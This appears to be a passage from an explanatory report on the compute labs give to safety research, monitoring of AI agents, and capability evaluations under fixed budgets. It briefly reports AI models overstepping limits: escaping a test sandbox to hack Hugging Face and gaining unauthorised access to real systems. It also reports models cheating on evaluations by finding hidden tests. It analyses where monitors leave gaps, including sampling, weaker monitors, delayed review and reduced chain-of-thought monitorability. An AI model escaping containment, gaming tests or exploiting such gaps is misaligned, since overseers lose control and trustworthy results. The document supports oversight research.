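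The four years end in July 2027, so it is too early to say that OpenAI has broken the literal promise. It could have given the team almost no compute by May 2024 and still keep the promise by providing most of the compute near the end. But compute that arrives in the fourth year is less useful than the same amount in the first, because the research it supports comes too late to affect the models built in the meantime.

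The remaining ambiguity is whose work counts. Suppose OpenAI was already using 10 units a year to test its products and filter their answers. If those units count, a promise of 20 a year requires only 10 new ones, and a promise of 5 a year requires none. Relabelling existing work in this way needn't be dishonest, since testing and filtering are safety work by an ordinary definition.

### Anthropic's 6%

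Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes figures that would help the public follow AI development, including how companies divide their compute. Anthropic reported that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development from July 13 to 20, 2026 went to safety work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. That work includes alignment, evaluations and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model (Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026)).

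Anthropic also gave a figure of 12% for safety's share of the compute used in research and development driven by AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some press reports misreported this second figure. For example, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) presented the 12% as the share of research compute that AI-driven work used.

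Safety's share may be higher among the agents because they mostly do everyday research work, such as writing code and analysing results, while the overall total also includes large training runs. If so, safety makes up more than 6% of Anthropic's research activity. Anthropic calls both figures conservative and points out that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on compute (Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*).

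A figure from a single week can also be misleading. Suppose safety work uses 6 of a company's 100 units of research compute, and one training run uses 40. When the run ends and its chips sit idle or go to serving customers, safety's share of research compute rises from 6% to 10% (6 of 60), even though the company is doing no more safety work. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators inside the company monitor figures like these, and a series of monitored figures would be more useful than one self-reported week.

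The 6% isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 20%, because OpenAI's promise covered all the compute it had secured, including whatever served customers. Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus for its public share sale helps to convert one figure into the other. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts the company's compute and infrastructure bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.95 billion, and estimates that at most 27% went to serving paying customers and at least 66% to training, research and internal use.

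If safety received 6% of that 66%, its share of all compute was about 4%, or roughly $360 million in six months. This estimate is rough because it applies a figure from one July week to the six months before it, and because "internal use" covers more than AI research. Anthropic's compute bill was nearly four times as large as in the first half of 2025, so a constant share would have meant almost four times as much money for safety. The published figure doesn't show whether safety's share has risen or fallen.

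Anthropic did not disclose in its draft prospectus how much it had spent on safety research, according to The Indian Express, which drew on Reuters' review of the draft in September. That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the company had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks. A compute share of 4% or 6% gives this claim little support, but it doesn't refute it, because the company's efforts also include staff time and policy work.

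Safety's share of published research is another rough measure. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* reports a clear decline in that share at Anthropic, with the caveat that the decline could only reflect product and capabilities teams publishing more.

Better records could settle some of these questions. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every computing job, recording its chip-hours and details such as the user and the model. They designed the system to verify a slowdown in research that makes AI more capable. They argue that with extra auditing it could limit errors to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, the error could exceed Anthropic's entire estimated safety share. Auditors could then use the log to catch a company that promised 20% and delivered 2%, but not one that promised 6% and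 delivered 4%.

### What a safety experiment costs

When chips are scarce, an experiment that uses $1 million of chip time can cost a company much more than $1 million. The company also gives up the value of the best alternative use of those chips, which economists call the *opportunity cost*.

Anthropic reported in its prospectus that it earned $16.29 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion on serving paying customers, or about $6.80 in revenue for each dollar spent on serving. It also stated that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. As a rough estimate, moving $1 million of chip time from a safety experiment to customers could therefore bring in up to about $6.8 million in revenue. The true figure is probably lower, because waiting customers may be willing to pay less than existing ones, and sales partners take a cut.

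The chips could also help train the next model. Anthropic uses far more compute for training and research than for serving customers, so it presumably expects that work to be at least as valuable in the long run. The Indian Express reports that the company said in the draft prospectus that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it must release them often to stay competitive.

Nobody reimburses Anthropic for the lost sales or the delayed model, so the reimbursement share in the payment rule is zero, and safety costs the company more than its accounts show.

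In the worked model, a provider that counts 30% of the benefit of safety spends 9 on it when each dollar of safety costs the provider a dollar. If each dollar of chip time costs the provider two dollars once it counts the forgone profit, it stops where 3/√s = 2, so its safety spending (s) falls by three quarters, to about 2.3.

The best amount of safety spending for society may also fall. If the forgone services would have been worth as much to the public as to the company, it drops from 100 to 25. But a customer whom Anthropic can't serve may buy a similar service from OpenAI, in which case Anthropic loses the whole sale while the customer loses very little. The best amount then stays closer to 100, and the gap between it and what the company chooses to spend widens.

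Plenty of money doesn't remove the problem in the short run. The newsletter thezvi notes that Anthropic held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. But the company says its current supply depends on capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier. Short-term compute typically costs more. Anthropic's compute is nearly fixed over a single quarter, so the main way for one team to get more is to take it from another. A safety team with a larger dollar budget could hire people but might still have to wait for chips.

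Managers can refuse a safety team's requests without being hostile to safety, because a product delay is easy to measure in weeks and lost sales, while an experiment may find nothing. Anthropic told investors in its draft prospectus that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, and that safety research competes with model development for limited compute, money and skilled researchers.

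Safety projects also compete with each other for resources. In May 2026, Anthropic postponed the first phase of its "Moonshot R&D" projects from May 15 to September 30 because it had moved the resources to another safety goal that it expected to bring greater benefits. The company may well have been right, and it published the change and the reason in its public record of changes to its safety goals. Outsiders learned less about the refused requests at OpenAI. Still, Anthropic made the promise and also decided when to change it.

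### Other reasons for a small share

Some safety research needs little compute. Infobae reports that Anthropic says so itself when it compares safety research with large training runs. For example, an interpretability researcher can study a model that the company has already trained. If most good safety experiments need little compute, 6% of research compute could be enough, and a promise of 20% might lead to wasteful experiments, just as expiring budgets lead to wasteful purchases in September.

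This explanation doesn't fit Kahn's account of OpenAI very well, because the team there repeatedly asked for more compute and had projects it couldn't run. It remains plausible for Anthropic. A record of how much compute the safety teams requested and how much management refused would be more informative than the share they used, since a low share with no refused requests would suggest that compute wasn't the constraint.

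A shortage of researchers could also keep down the share of compute that goes to safety research, since a team of 25 people can only design and interpret so many experiments. This shortage may matter less over time, because a researcher who can hand experiments to AI agents can probably use far more compute than one who runs each experiment personally. Business Today reports that in 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, with human oversight.

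Managers may also honestly disagree with a safety team about which research is useful. When Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike's criticism, they emphasised testing the models then under development much more than theoretical work on controlling future ones. A manager who held that view would refuse many of Superalignment's requests even if the compute had no commercial use. But the view is convenient for a company with products to launch, and outsiders can't tell from a refusal which motive mattered more. If the disagreement were mainly about methods, we should expect the refused compute to have gone to testing the models under development. OpenAI gave no figures in its statement to the senators showing whether it did.

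The boundary between safety and ordinary product development is also unclear. Teaching a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. Counting all such work as safety, rather than only some of it, could raise the share considerably even if the research stayed the same. Monitoring models in use also takes compute, which a company could count as safety research or as a running cost.

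The evidence at OpenAI points to scarce compute and management's priorities, but it isn't enough to separate their effects. Anthropic's 6% is compatible with any of these explanations.

### Delays and reassigned staff in late 2026

Anthropic took a more costly step on November 30, 2026, when it postponed pre-training, the first large stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that the company would use the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, from theft (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. By contrast, OpenAI had paused some training earlier that year after finding that its models had hacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face (Ghaffary, *Anthropic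 says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*).

Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders (Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). That second group is only about 2% of the roughly 5,300 employees the company had in September, but the transfers matter more than this share suggests because many of the people come from the teams that make Claude more capable. The transfers are also some evidence that a shortage of people had been limiting safety work, since Anthropic would have had less reason to move so many staff if chips were the only constraint.

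Some safety work protects the company as much as the public. Mathur reports that Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters to make its model weights and other technology harder to steal. This work is easier to justify to shareholders than research into whether a future model might deceive its users.

Anthropic described the change in terms of time and staff rather than compute. Chips that were not training the new model in December could have run safety experiments or served customers. A slowdown frees compute, but a safety team still has to compete for it. In a hypothetical example by Dean and Larsen, capabilities research takes 66% of a company's compute without a slowdown and 20% with one, while 51% goes to customers during the slowdown.

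How much Anthropic lost through the delay is uncertain. Amodei called such delays "costly" (Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), and six weeks is a substantial part of a lead among American companies that he says is often only a few months. Amodei claimed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had given up revenue or much of its commercial lead at many points for the sake of its mission. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, from the newsletter thezvi, judges the company's record as mixed because it sometimes accepts a short-term loss to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

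*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks, during which the company's value had fallen from $2 trillion to around $1.3 trillion, so the rise could have had several causes. Investors may have thought that caution would prevent an expensive accident, or that the freed chips would earn more from customers. Either way, the reaction counts against the assumption that a safety delay must lower a company's market value.

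Amodei wrote that Anthropic hopes to formalise its new measures over time. Until it does, management can return the staff to their old teams without breaking a promise.

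## What happens when monitoring must fit a fixed compute allowance?

A company can run a safety experiment once and keep the result, but it has to monitor an AI agent for as long as the agent is working. Monitoring therefore needs more compute as the agents do more work. If management fixes the compute for monitoring while that work grows every month, someone has to decide what to stop checking.

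### What OpenAI added after July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a closed environment where the company was testing their hacking skills, and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published a month later, describes the company's monitoring before and after the breach.

Before the breach, OpenAI monitored its internal coding agents and long-running sessions. It focused on internal use of its most advanced models and on their reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), because it considered this work the riskiest. It did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools, such as code execution.

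A company can monitor nearly all of one kind of work and still leave gaps elsewhere. OpenAI said it monitored around 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and reviewed it about 30 minutes later, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026). That figure may have been too high, because METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, later found that about 10% of the coding traffic OpenAI meant to monitor might have gone unreviewed between May and July (Diario TI, *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes*, 2026).

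OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. For the stronger Astra, it also monitors all other inference with tools. When the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

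OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it covers, though this varies a lot between workloads. A spokesperson said OpenAI would not pass the cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI therefore bears the whole cost, at least until it next sets its prices. It has not disclosed how much of its total compute it monitors. Monitoring would take 2% of the total if it covered a tenth of OpenAI's compute, and 10% if it covered half.

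OpenAI does not attribute the earlier gaps to a budget. Too little compute could have led it to monitor only the riskiest work, but so could too few engineers or a mistaken view of where the risk lay. The calculations that follow therefore show what a fixed allowance would do, not what caused the breach.

### A fixed allowance and growing use

Suppose full monitoring of 100 units of work takes 20 units of compute, as in OpenAI's estimate, and management fixes the allowance at 20. Suppose also that the monitor catches 90% of the serious events in the work it examines. If the company can't check everything but keeps checking just as thoroughly, it picks which work to check at random.

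| Units of work | Compute needed to monitor all of it | Allowance | Share of work monitored | Serious events caught, out of every 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 9 |
| 200 | 40 | 20 | 50% | 4.5 |
| 400 | 80 | 20 | 25% | 2.25 |

More work will probably also bring more serious events. If they rise from 10 to 20 and then 40, the company will catch 9 each time. A manager who tracked only the number caught would see no change, while the number missed rose from 1 to 31.

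The use of AI agents can grow quickly. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, up 62% from September, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth a day, up 105%. One month's growth may not continue, and list prices are only a rough guide to compute. But if work did grow by 62% a month, a fixed allowance that could monitor all of it today would cover 62% of it after one month and 38% after two.

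A company can avoid this by setting the monitoring allowance as a percentage of the work. If the allowance is 20%, a company with 120 units of compute can use 100 for work and 20 for monitoring. When its capacity doubles, it can use 200 for work and 40 for monitoring.

A company is most tempted to depart from such a rule when its total compute is fixed for the next few months. If it moves 10 of its 20 monitoring units to research, it gets 10% more research done. The remaining 10 units can monitor only 50 of the 110 units of research, so coverage falls to about 45%. As with refused safety experiments, managers will see the gain much sooner than the loss.

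Still, full monitoring may be easy to justify when the alternative is to give up the agents. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their most advanced coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's compute. Agents this valuable would probably still be worth using if monitoring increased their compute use by a fifth.

### Samples and the riskiest work

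A developer with too small an allowance can check a sample of the work, check only the riskiest work, run a low-compute filter before a high-compute review, check everything less thoroughly, or run less work. Some of these options use less compute and still catch about as many serious events. Others catch fewer, and the developer's usual figures don't show the difference.

A random sample is an efficient way to learn how common a behaviour is. Suppose there are a million transcripts of what agents did, and the agents cheated on their task in 1% of them. A sample of 0.2%, or 2,000 transcripts, will contain about 20 cases, enough to notice the problem. But if an agent does something dangerous in only one transcript, the chance that the sample includes it is only 1 in 500.

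Diario TI reports that Anthropic reviewed part of its internal traffic at a rate of 0.2%, and that this part included the incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic says most of its high-risk internal use takes place where it has monitoring, but it doesn't publish percentages.

Checking the riskiest work can catch many more serious events than checking a random sample. In the table's last row, suppose the company can identify 100 units of work that account for 80% of the serious events. If it uses its whole allowance on those units, it catches 7.2 of every 10 serious events instead of 2.25.

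This saving depends on the company knowing where the risk is. If those 100 units account for only 10% of the events, the company catches 0.9 of every 10, fewer than it would by choosing at random. It may not discover the mistake, because it finds problems only in the work it checks. A company can easily underrate the risk in evaluations, since they run in closed environments meant to keep the model away from real systems. It can guard against this error by also checking a small random sample of the work it considers safe.

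### Cheap filters before costly reviews

OpenAI's new system starts with small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a short piece of text. The detectors pass possible problems to automated investigators that use progressively more compute.

Suppose a company fully reviews all its work, using 20 units of compute per 100 units of work. It then adds a filter that uses 1 unit per 100 and sends only 5% of the work on for full review. For 400 units of work, the filter uses 4 units of compute and the reviews use another 4, for a total of 8 instead of 80. If the filter passes on 90% of the serious events and the reviews catch 90% of those, the company catches 8.1 of every 10, slightly fewer than if it reviewed everything. It does this with a tenth of the compute, and could use some of the 72 units it saved to check the filter.

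OpenAI's 20% already includes its filters, so the company can't make the same saving again. Filters can also be expensive. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) note in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that Anthropic found classifiers that check a model's output for violations in real time can raise inference costs by over 20%. They add that storing and processing a full log of what agents do can become impractically expensive.

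Anthropic's September 2026 post on the pace of AI development gives the most detailed public figures for a system with several stages. The company proposes to judge its oversight by coverage, latency and how often monitors escalate cases, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its main internal platform. A monitor checked every action before it happened, as Soni also reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Of more than a billion decisions that month, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000.

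A separate system examines transcripts after the agents have acted. Mint reports that it flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review and that about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person. Infobae reports that the system flags one or two in every 1,000. If both figures describe the same transcripts, the system examines about 50 to 100 million a week, and a person sees about one in every 1 to 2 million.

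That may be enough if the automated reviews rank cases well. But if Anthropic sets the number by how much its staff can read, human review is also a fixed allowance. In June, Help Net Security reported that human review in Anthropic's monitoring amounted to roughly thirty summaries a week. Judging by the two figures, which may not measure quite the same thing, human review seems to have grown much less than the agents' work. If 80 cases a week deserved a person's attention and staff had time for 50, the other 30 would wait or go unread.

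Anthropic's 100% coverage figure means every action goes through a monitor. It doesn't measure the share of harmful actions the monitor would block. It also doesn't necessarily conflict with the 0.2% sample, which comes from data up to mid-July and may concern other platforms.

Companies can also save compute and staff time by removing rules from a filter. Researchers from the University of Oxford and SaferAI warn, according to Help Net Security, that companies may gradually drop monitoring rules that have never flagged anything real. Removing a useless rule is efficient, but a useful rule against a rare danger can look just as useless. If the danger arises on average once every five years, the rule has about an 80% chance of flagging nothing real in a given year.

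### Less thorough checks

A company can also monitor all of its work with a smaller model, or give the monitor less time to reason. In the table's last row, monitoring could then use 5 units of compute per 100 units of work instead of 20. If this weaker monitor caught half of the serious events, the company would catch 5 of every 10, compared with 2.25 if it monitored a random quarter of the work thoroughly.

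So less thorough monitoring can be the sensible choice under a fixed allowance. But if the company publishes only its coverage, outsiders can't see the reduction, because coverage stays at 100% while the number of events caught falls from 9 to 5. They would also need the results of tests in which the company plants known violations and counts how many its monitors find.

Delayed monitoring has a similar effect. A company may save money by reviewing transcripts later, when chips are idle. But Help Net Security notes that a warning can arrive after staff have accepted the agent's code. The company may still record the event as caught, even though the monitor did not prevent it.

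### The monitorability tax

How much a monitor catches also depends on the model it is monitoring. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act or answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested how well a second model could use this text to work out what the first had done.

The 13 evaluations were of three kinds. In the first, researchers changed something about a task and tested whether the monitor could tell why the model's behaviour had changed. In the second, the monitor had to identify the steps the model took to solve a problem with only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematical problem that requires a certain theorem. In the third, the monitor had to predict something measurable about the result, such as whether the model had cheated on a coding task. In almost every setting, monitors did much better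 with the chain of thought than with only the model's actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer also tended to be easier to monitor.

The researchers then trained a series of models, the largest with about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the smallest. They gave each model the same further training in mathematics, science and coding, and ran it at several levels of reasoning effort. They compared how easy the models were to monitor when they did equally well on standard tests of ability.

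A small model that reasoned at length could match the capability of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. However, it needed more inference compute, which the researchers call a *monitorability tax*. They also use the term for the capability a developer gives up by choosing the small model, since the larger one would be somewhat more capable if it used the extra compute to reason for longer. OpenAI describes this loss of capability as slight and the gain in monitorability as large.

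Suppose a large model uses 10 units of compute for a job, a small one uses 15, and monitoring adds 20% to each. With 120 units, the developer could complete 10 monitored jobs with the large model but only 6 with the small one. A manager with fixed compute and a list of jobs to finish will be inclined to choose the large model, even if a monitor would catch less with it.

The experiment leaves the size of the tax uncertain. The researchers trained each model only once, and one model differed noticeably from the others. They tested capability on tasks similar to those used in training, and they didn't account for the longer wait for an answer.

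Another method that uses less compute is to ask the model follow-up questions about what it did and let the monitor read its reasoning about those as well. In tests, this helped most when the model had reasoned briefly the first time. A developer can ask the questions only in suspicious cases, so the method could save compute, though the results are preliminary.

Newer models may be harder to monitor regardless of the compute allowance. The 2025 study found no material loss of monitorability in two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs. But OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026, describes the model as substantially less monitorable than earlier ones, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

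A design that saves compute may be part of the reason. Fortune (2026) describes reports that Astra uses a method called recurrent depth, which reduces the computing power needed for each prompt but leaves some of the reasoning outside the written chain of thought. If so, the developer saves compute on every prompt, but its monitors have less to read. Suppose that, even with full coverage, they then catch 60% of serious events instead of 90%. A larger monitoring allowance might not recover the lost 30 percentage points.

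### Running less

A developer with 20 units for monitoring can also limit its work to the 100 units it can monitor fully. It still catches 9 of every 10 serious events, and fewer occur in total. The developer gives up the other work and everyone inside the company can see the delay, so this is neither an efficient saving nor a hidden cut.

OpenAI partly did this in the summer of 2026, when it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring. It wrote that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

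After OpenAI found on August 7 that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, it required stricter security for work on the model. In the following week, OpenAI moved some of its compute to other work. The chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other classes of model rose by 17.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

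Some of that work may have needed less monitoring, because the rule that covers all inference with tools applies only to Astra. Work on less capable models is probably safer on average. But according to Axios, as cited by The Next Web, Astra wasn't involved in the Hugging Face breach, so a company can't assume its other models are safe to leave unmonitored.

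## What do AI evaluations miss when their budget is fixed?

Monitoring can catch harmful actions only once a model is in use. Before then, a developer or an outside evaluator gives the model test tasks and counts how many it completes, to find out whether it could, for example, break into a company's network. Evaluators also have a fixed amount of money, a limited number of days with the model, and usually a cap on the compute for each attempt. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because it ran out of budget.

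### What an evaluation costs

Running the model is often the cheap part of an evaluation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests new models, gave models 50 million tokens for each attempt at a hacking task. The average attempt cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*.

People cost more than compute. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes an evaluation with six attempts at each task, or about 1,000 in total. The attempts should take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks, tasks need fixing, and reviewers have to check suspicious results by hand. Some models cheat, for instance by finding the hidden tests that will score their work. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026,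 it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same kind of setup. The result therefore depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating (METR, 2026).

Evaluators also pay people to do the tasks. METR and AISI both report a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. Suppose an evaluator times three experts on a 16-hour task and pays each $100 an hour. Even if all three finish, that costs $4,800, the same as 480 of AISI's long attempts.

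METR's January 2026 suite had 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. If the estimates for long tasks are 50% too high, a model with a reported horizon of 12 hours has an actual horizon of 8 hours.

Some work also needs expert graders. In the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the organisers would have to repeat this effort for every new system.

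Finally, evaluators need new tasks as models improve. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the enlarged January suite "nearly saturated", meaning the best models could do almost all of it. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored the designs and found none useful. Such a task can reveal weaknesses that automatic scoring would miss, but it takes time from people who could be designing other tests.

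An evaluator with a fixed budget will find it easier to add attempts at existing tasks than to add long tasks with measured human completion times. Unfortunately, we learn the most about the strongest models from the long tasks.

### Abilities that rarely appear

More attempts are still worth having, because a model can succeed at the same task on one attempt and fail on the next. If it succeeds in a fraction p of attempts, the chance of seeing at least one success in n independent attempts is

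1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of attempts that succeed | Chance of a success in 6 attempts | In 50 attempts | In 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% | 39.5% | 95% |
| 5% | 26.5% | 92.3% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 46.9% | 99.5% | almost 100% |
| 40% | 95.3% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

If a model fails all six attempts at a task, the evaluator can be fairly confident only that its success rate is below about 40%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1%, the evaluator would need to see the model fail all of 300 attempts.

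A 1% success rate hardly affects a model's average score, but it can matter a great deal for safety. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* notes that a model may have an ability but show it inconsistently, so an attacker may only need the money to keep trying. At $10 an attempt, a 1% success rate means an average of $1,000 per successful attack. An evaluator that spends $500 on 50 attempts would miss the ability about 60% of the time. Making 300 attempts would cost $3,000 for one task and $213,000 for a suite of 71 tasks.

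The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, since an evaluator usually has several tasks that test similar skills. If a model had a 1% chance of success on each attempt at fifty such tasks, the evaluator would probably see at least one success in 300 attempts, six per task. But the calculation assumes attempts are independent. If a model fails because the evaluator gave it poor instructions or left out a necessary tool, it may fail all 300 times for the same reason.

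Even tests of more common abilities vary from run to run. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 very difficult mathematics problems. The model solved six problems in each run and eight in total, so it solved only four of them both times. Epoch used the web app for one run and its own software for the other, which may explain part of the difference.

### A $300 limit on open problems

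In September 2026 Epoch AI published a test of 68 unsolved conjectures posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose ones he considered important and difficult. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, and the attempt ended when the model had spent $300 or worked for 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the four other models solved none (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). The test measures what models can solve within those limits, but it can miss what they could solve with more money or time.

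Epoch then made further, less systematic attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and different setups. Across all its attempts, Astra solved five.

| Problem | Attempts that solved it | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every solution to the last three problems cost more than $300, so the official score left out problems that Astra could solve with a little more money. But finding these extra solutions was expensive. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Epoch also made 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems without solving any, so an evaluator could reasonably decide to spend its money elsewhere. Those failures don't show that Astra couldn't solve the problems, because a model that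 solves a problem 10% of the time still has a 73% chance of failing all of three attempts.

The price of compute also affected the result. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software counted the spending at the lower prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. Attempts that the software stopped at $300 had actually cost $545 to $572. During the benchmark run, Astra solved problem 1 for $405, and Adamczewski and Bloom excluded that solution from the score once they knew the real price. If OpenAI had priced Astra like the older model, Astra would have scored three for the same work. A dollar limit is sensible for testing what a user can afford, but it makes the result depend on current prices.

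Epoch's method of checking proofs probably also reduced the number of problems Astra solved. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. This saves the evaluator from hiring referees, but the translation uses up part of the model's $300 budget. An earlier AI proof about another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, so Astra may have found correct arguments that it did not have the budget to translate.

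Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, many of them in a single release of proofs from OpenAI. Anyone who had taken September's 3% as a forecast would have expected far fewer. However, OpenAI may have used a stronger model as well as more compute, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the $300 limit.

### Longer attempts at hacking tasks

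Extra attempts can't make up for attempts that are too short. AISI built a simulated attack on a corporate network, called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model it tested could complete the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million tokens per attempt, 300 attempts would presumably have failed as one did.

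AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A later version of the same model succeeded in six of ten. If the true success rate is 30%, the chance that every attempt fails is 3% with ten attempts but 34% with three. An evaluator with a fixed total budget therefore has to choose between a few long attempts, which may miss an ability through bad luck, and many short ones, which may end too early to show it.

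A token limit affects long tasks most because models need more tokens for work that takes people longer. AISI found this pattern in its own hacking tasks and in METR's software tasks. A task that takes a person an hour typically requires millions of tokens, and one that takes a week requires billions. Models solved about 8% of AISI's shorter hacking tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

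Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million also increased the strongest models' time horizon on these tasks from about 2 hours to 14, at a success rate of 80%. Newer models made better use of the additional tokens, so the larger limit made progress over the past year look about 60% faster. A government that saw only the results at 2.5 million tokens could underestimate both what models can do now and how fast they are improving.

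Extra compute makes much less difference in some other fields. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared the usual limits for several tests with much larger ones:

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Larger limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
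| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

HealthBench uses its own point scale, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems and varied widely. But the small gains for software and medicine suggest that an evaluator can sometimes keep its limit and lose very little, though it has to try a larger limit at least once to find out.

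The researchers also let models submit many answers to a task and counted the best one. In half of the tests, they told the model whether each answer was right. These choices raised the scores, and they are more realistic for some dangers than for others. A hacker can see whether an attack worked and try again, but a doctor can't try several answers on a patient.

Time limits can mislead in a similar way. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compares two *harnesses*, Codex and Terminus-2, which are software that connects a model to its tools. At the standard time limit, OpenAI's models scored much higher with Codex than with Terminus-2. Most of that gap disappeared when the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long, so it had mostly been a difference in speed.

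### Why evaluators still set limits

Without a common budget, it is hard to tell whether one model is better than another or its developer simply spent more. Companies announce the open problems their models solve but often don't disclose how many they tried or what the attempts cost. Adamczewski and Bloom chose their problems in advance, gave every model the same budget and published the failures, so readers can tell that Astra did better than the other four models under the same conditions.

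AISI limits its hacking tasks to 2.5 million tokens for a similar reason. It says in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this limit makes its results understate what models can do. But without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon for them. It would need longer tasks to do so, and its suite has only six that take eight hours or more.

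A low budget, the same for every model, can be enough to rank models, though the ranking can change with the budget because newer models gain more from a larger budget. To decide whether a model is safe to release, evaluators need a budget closer to what a determined attacker would spend.

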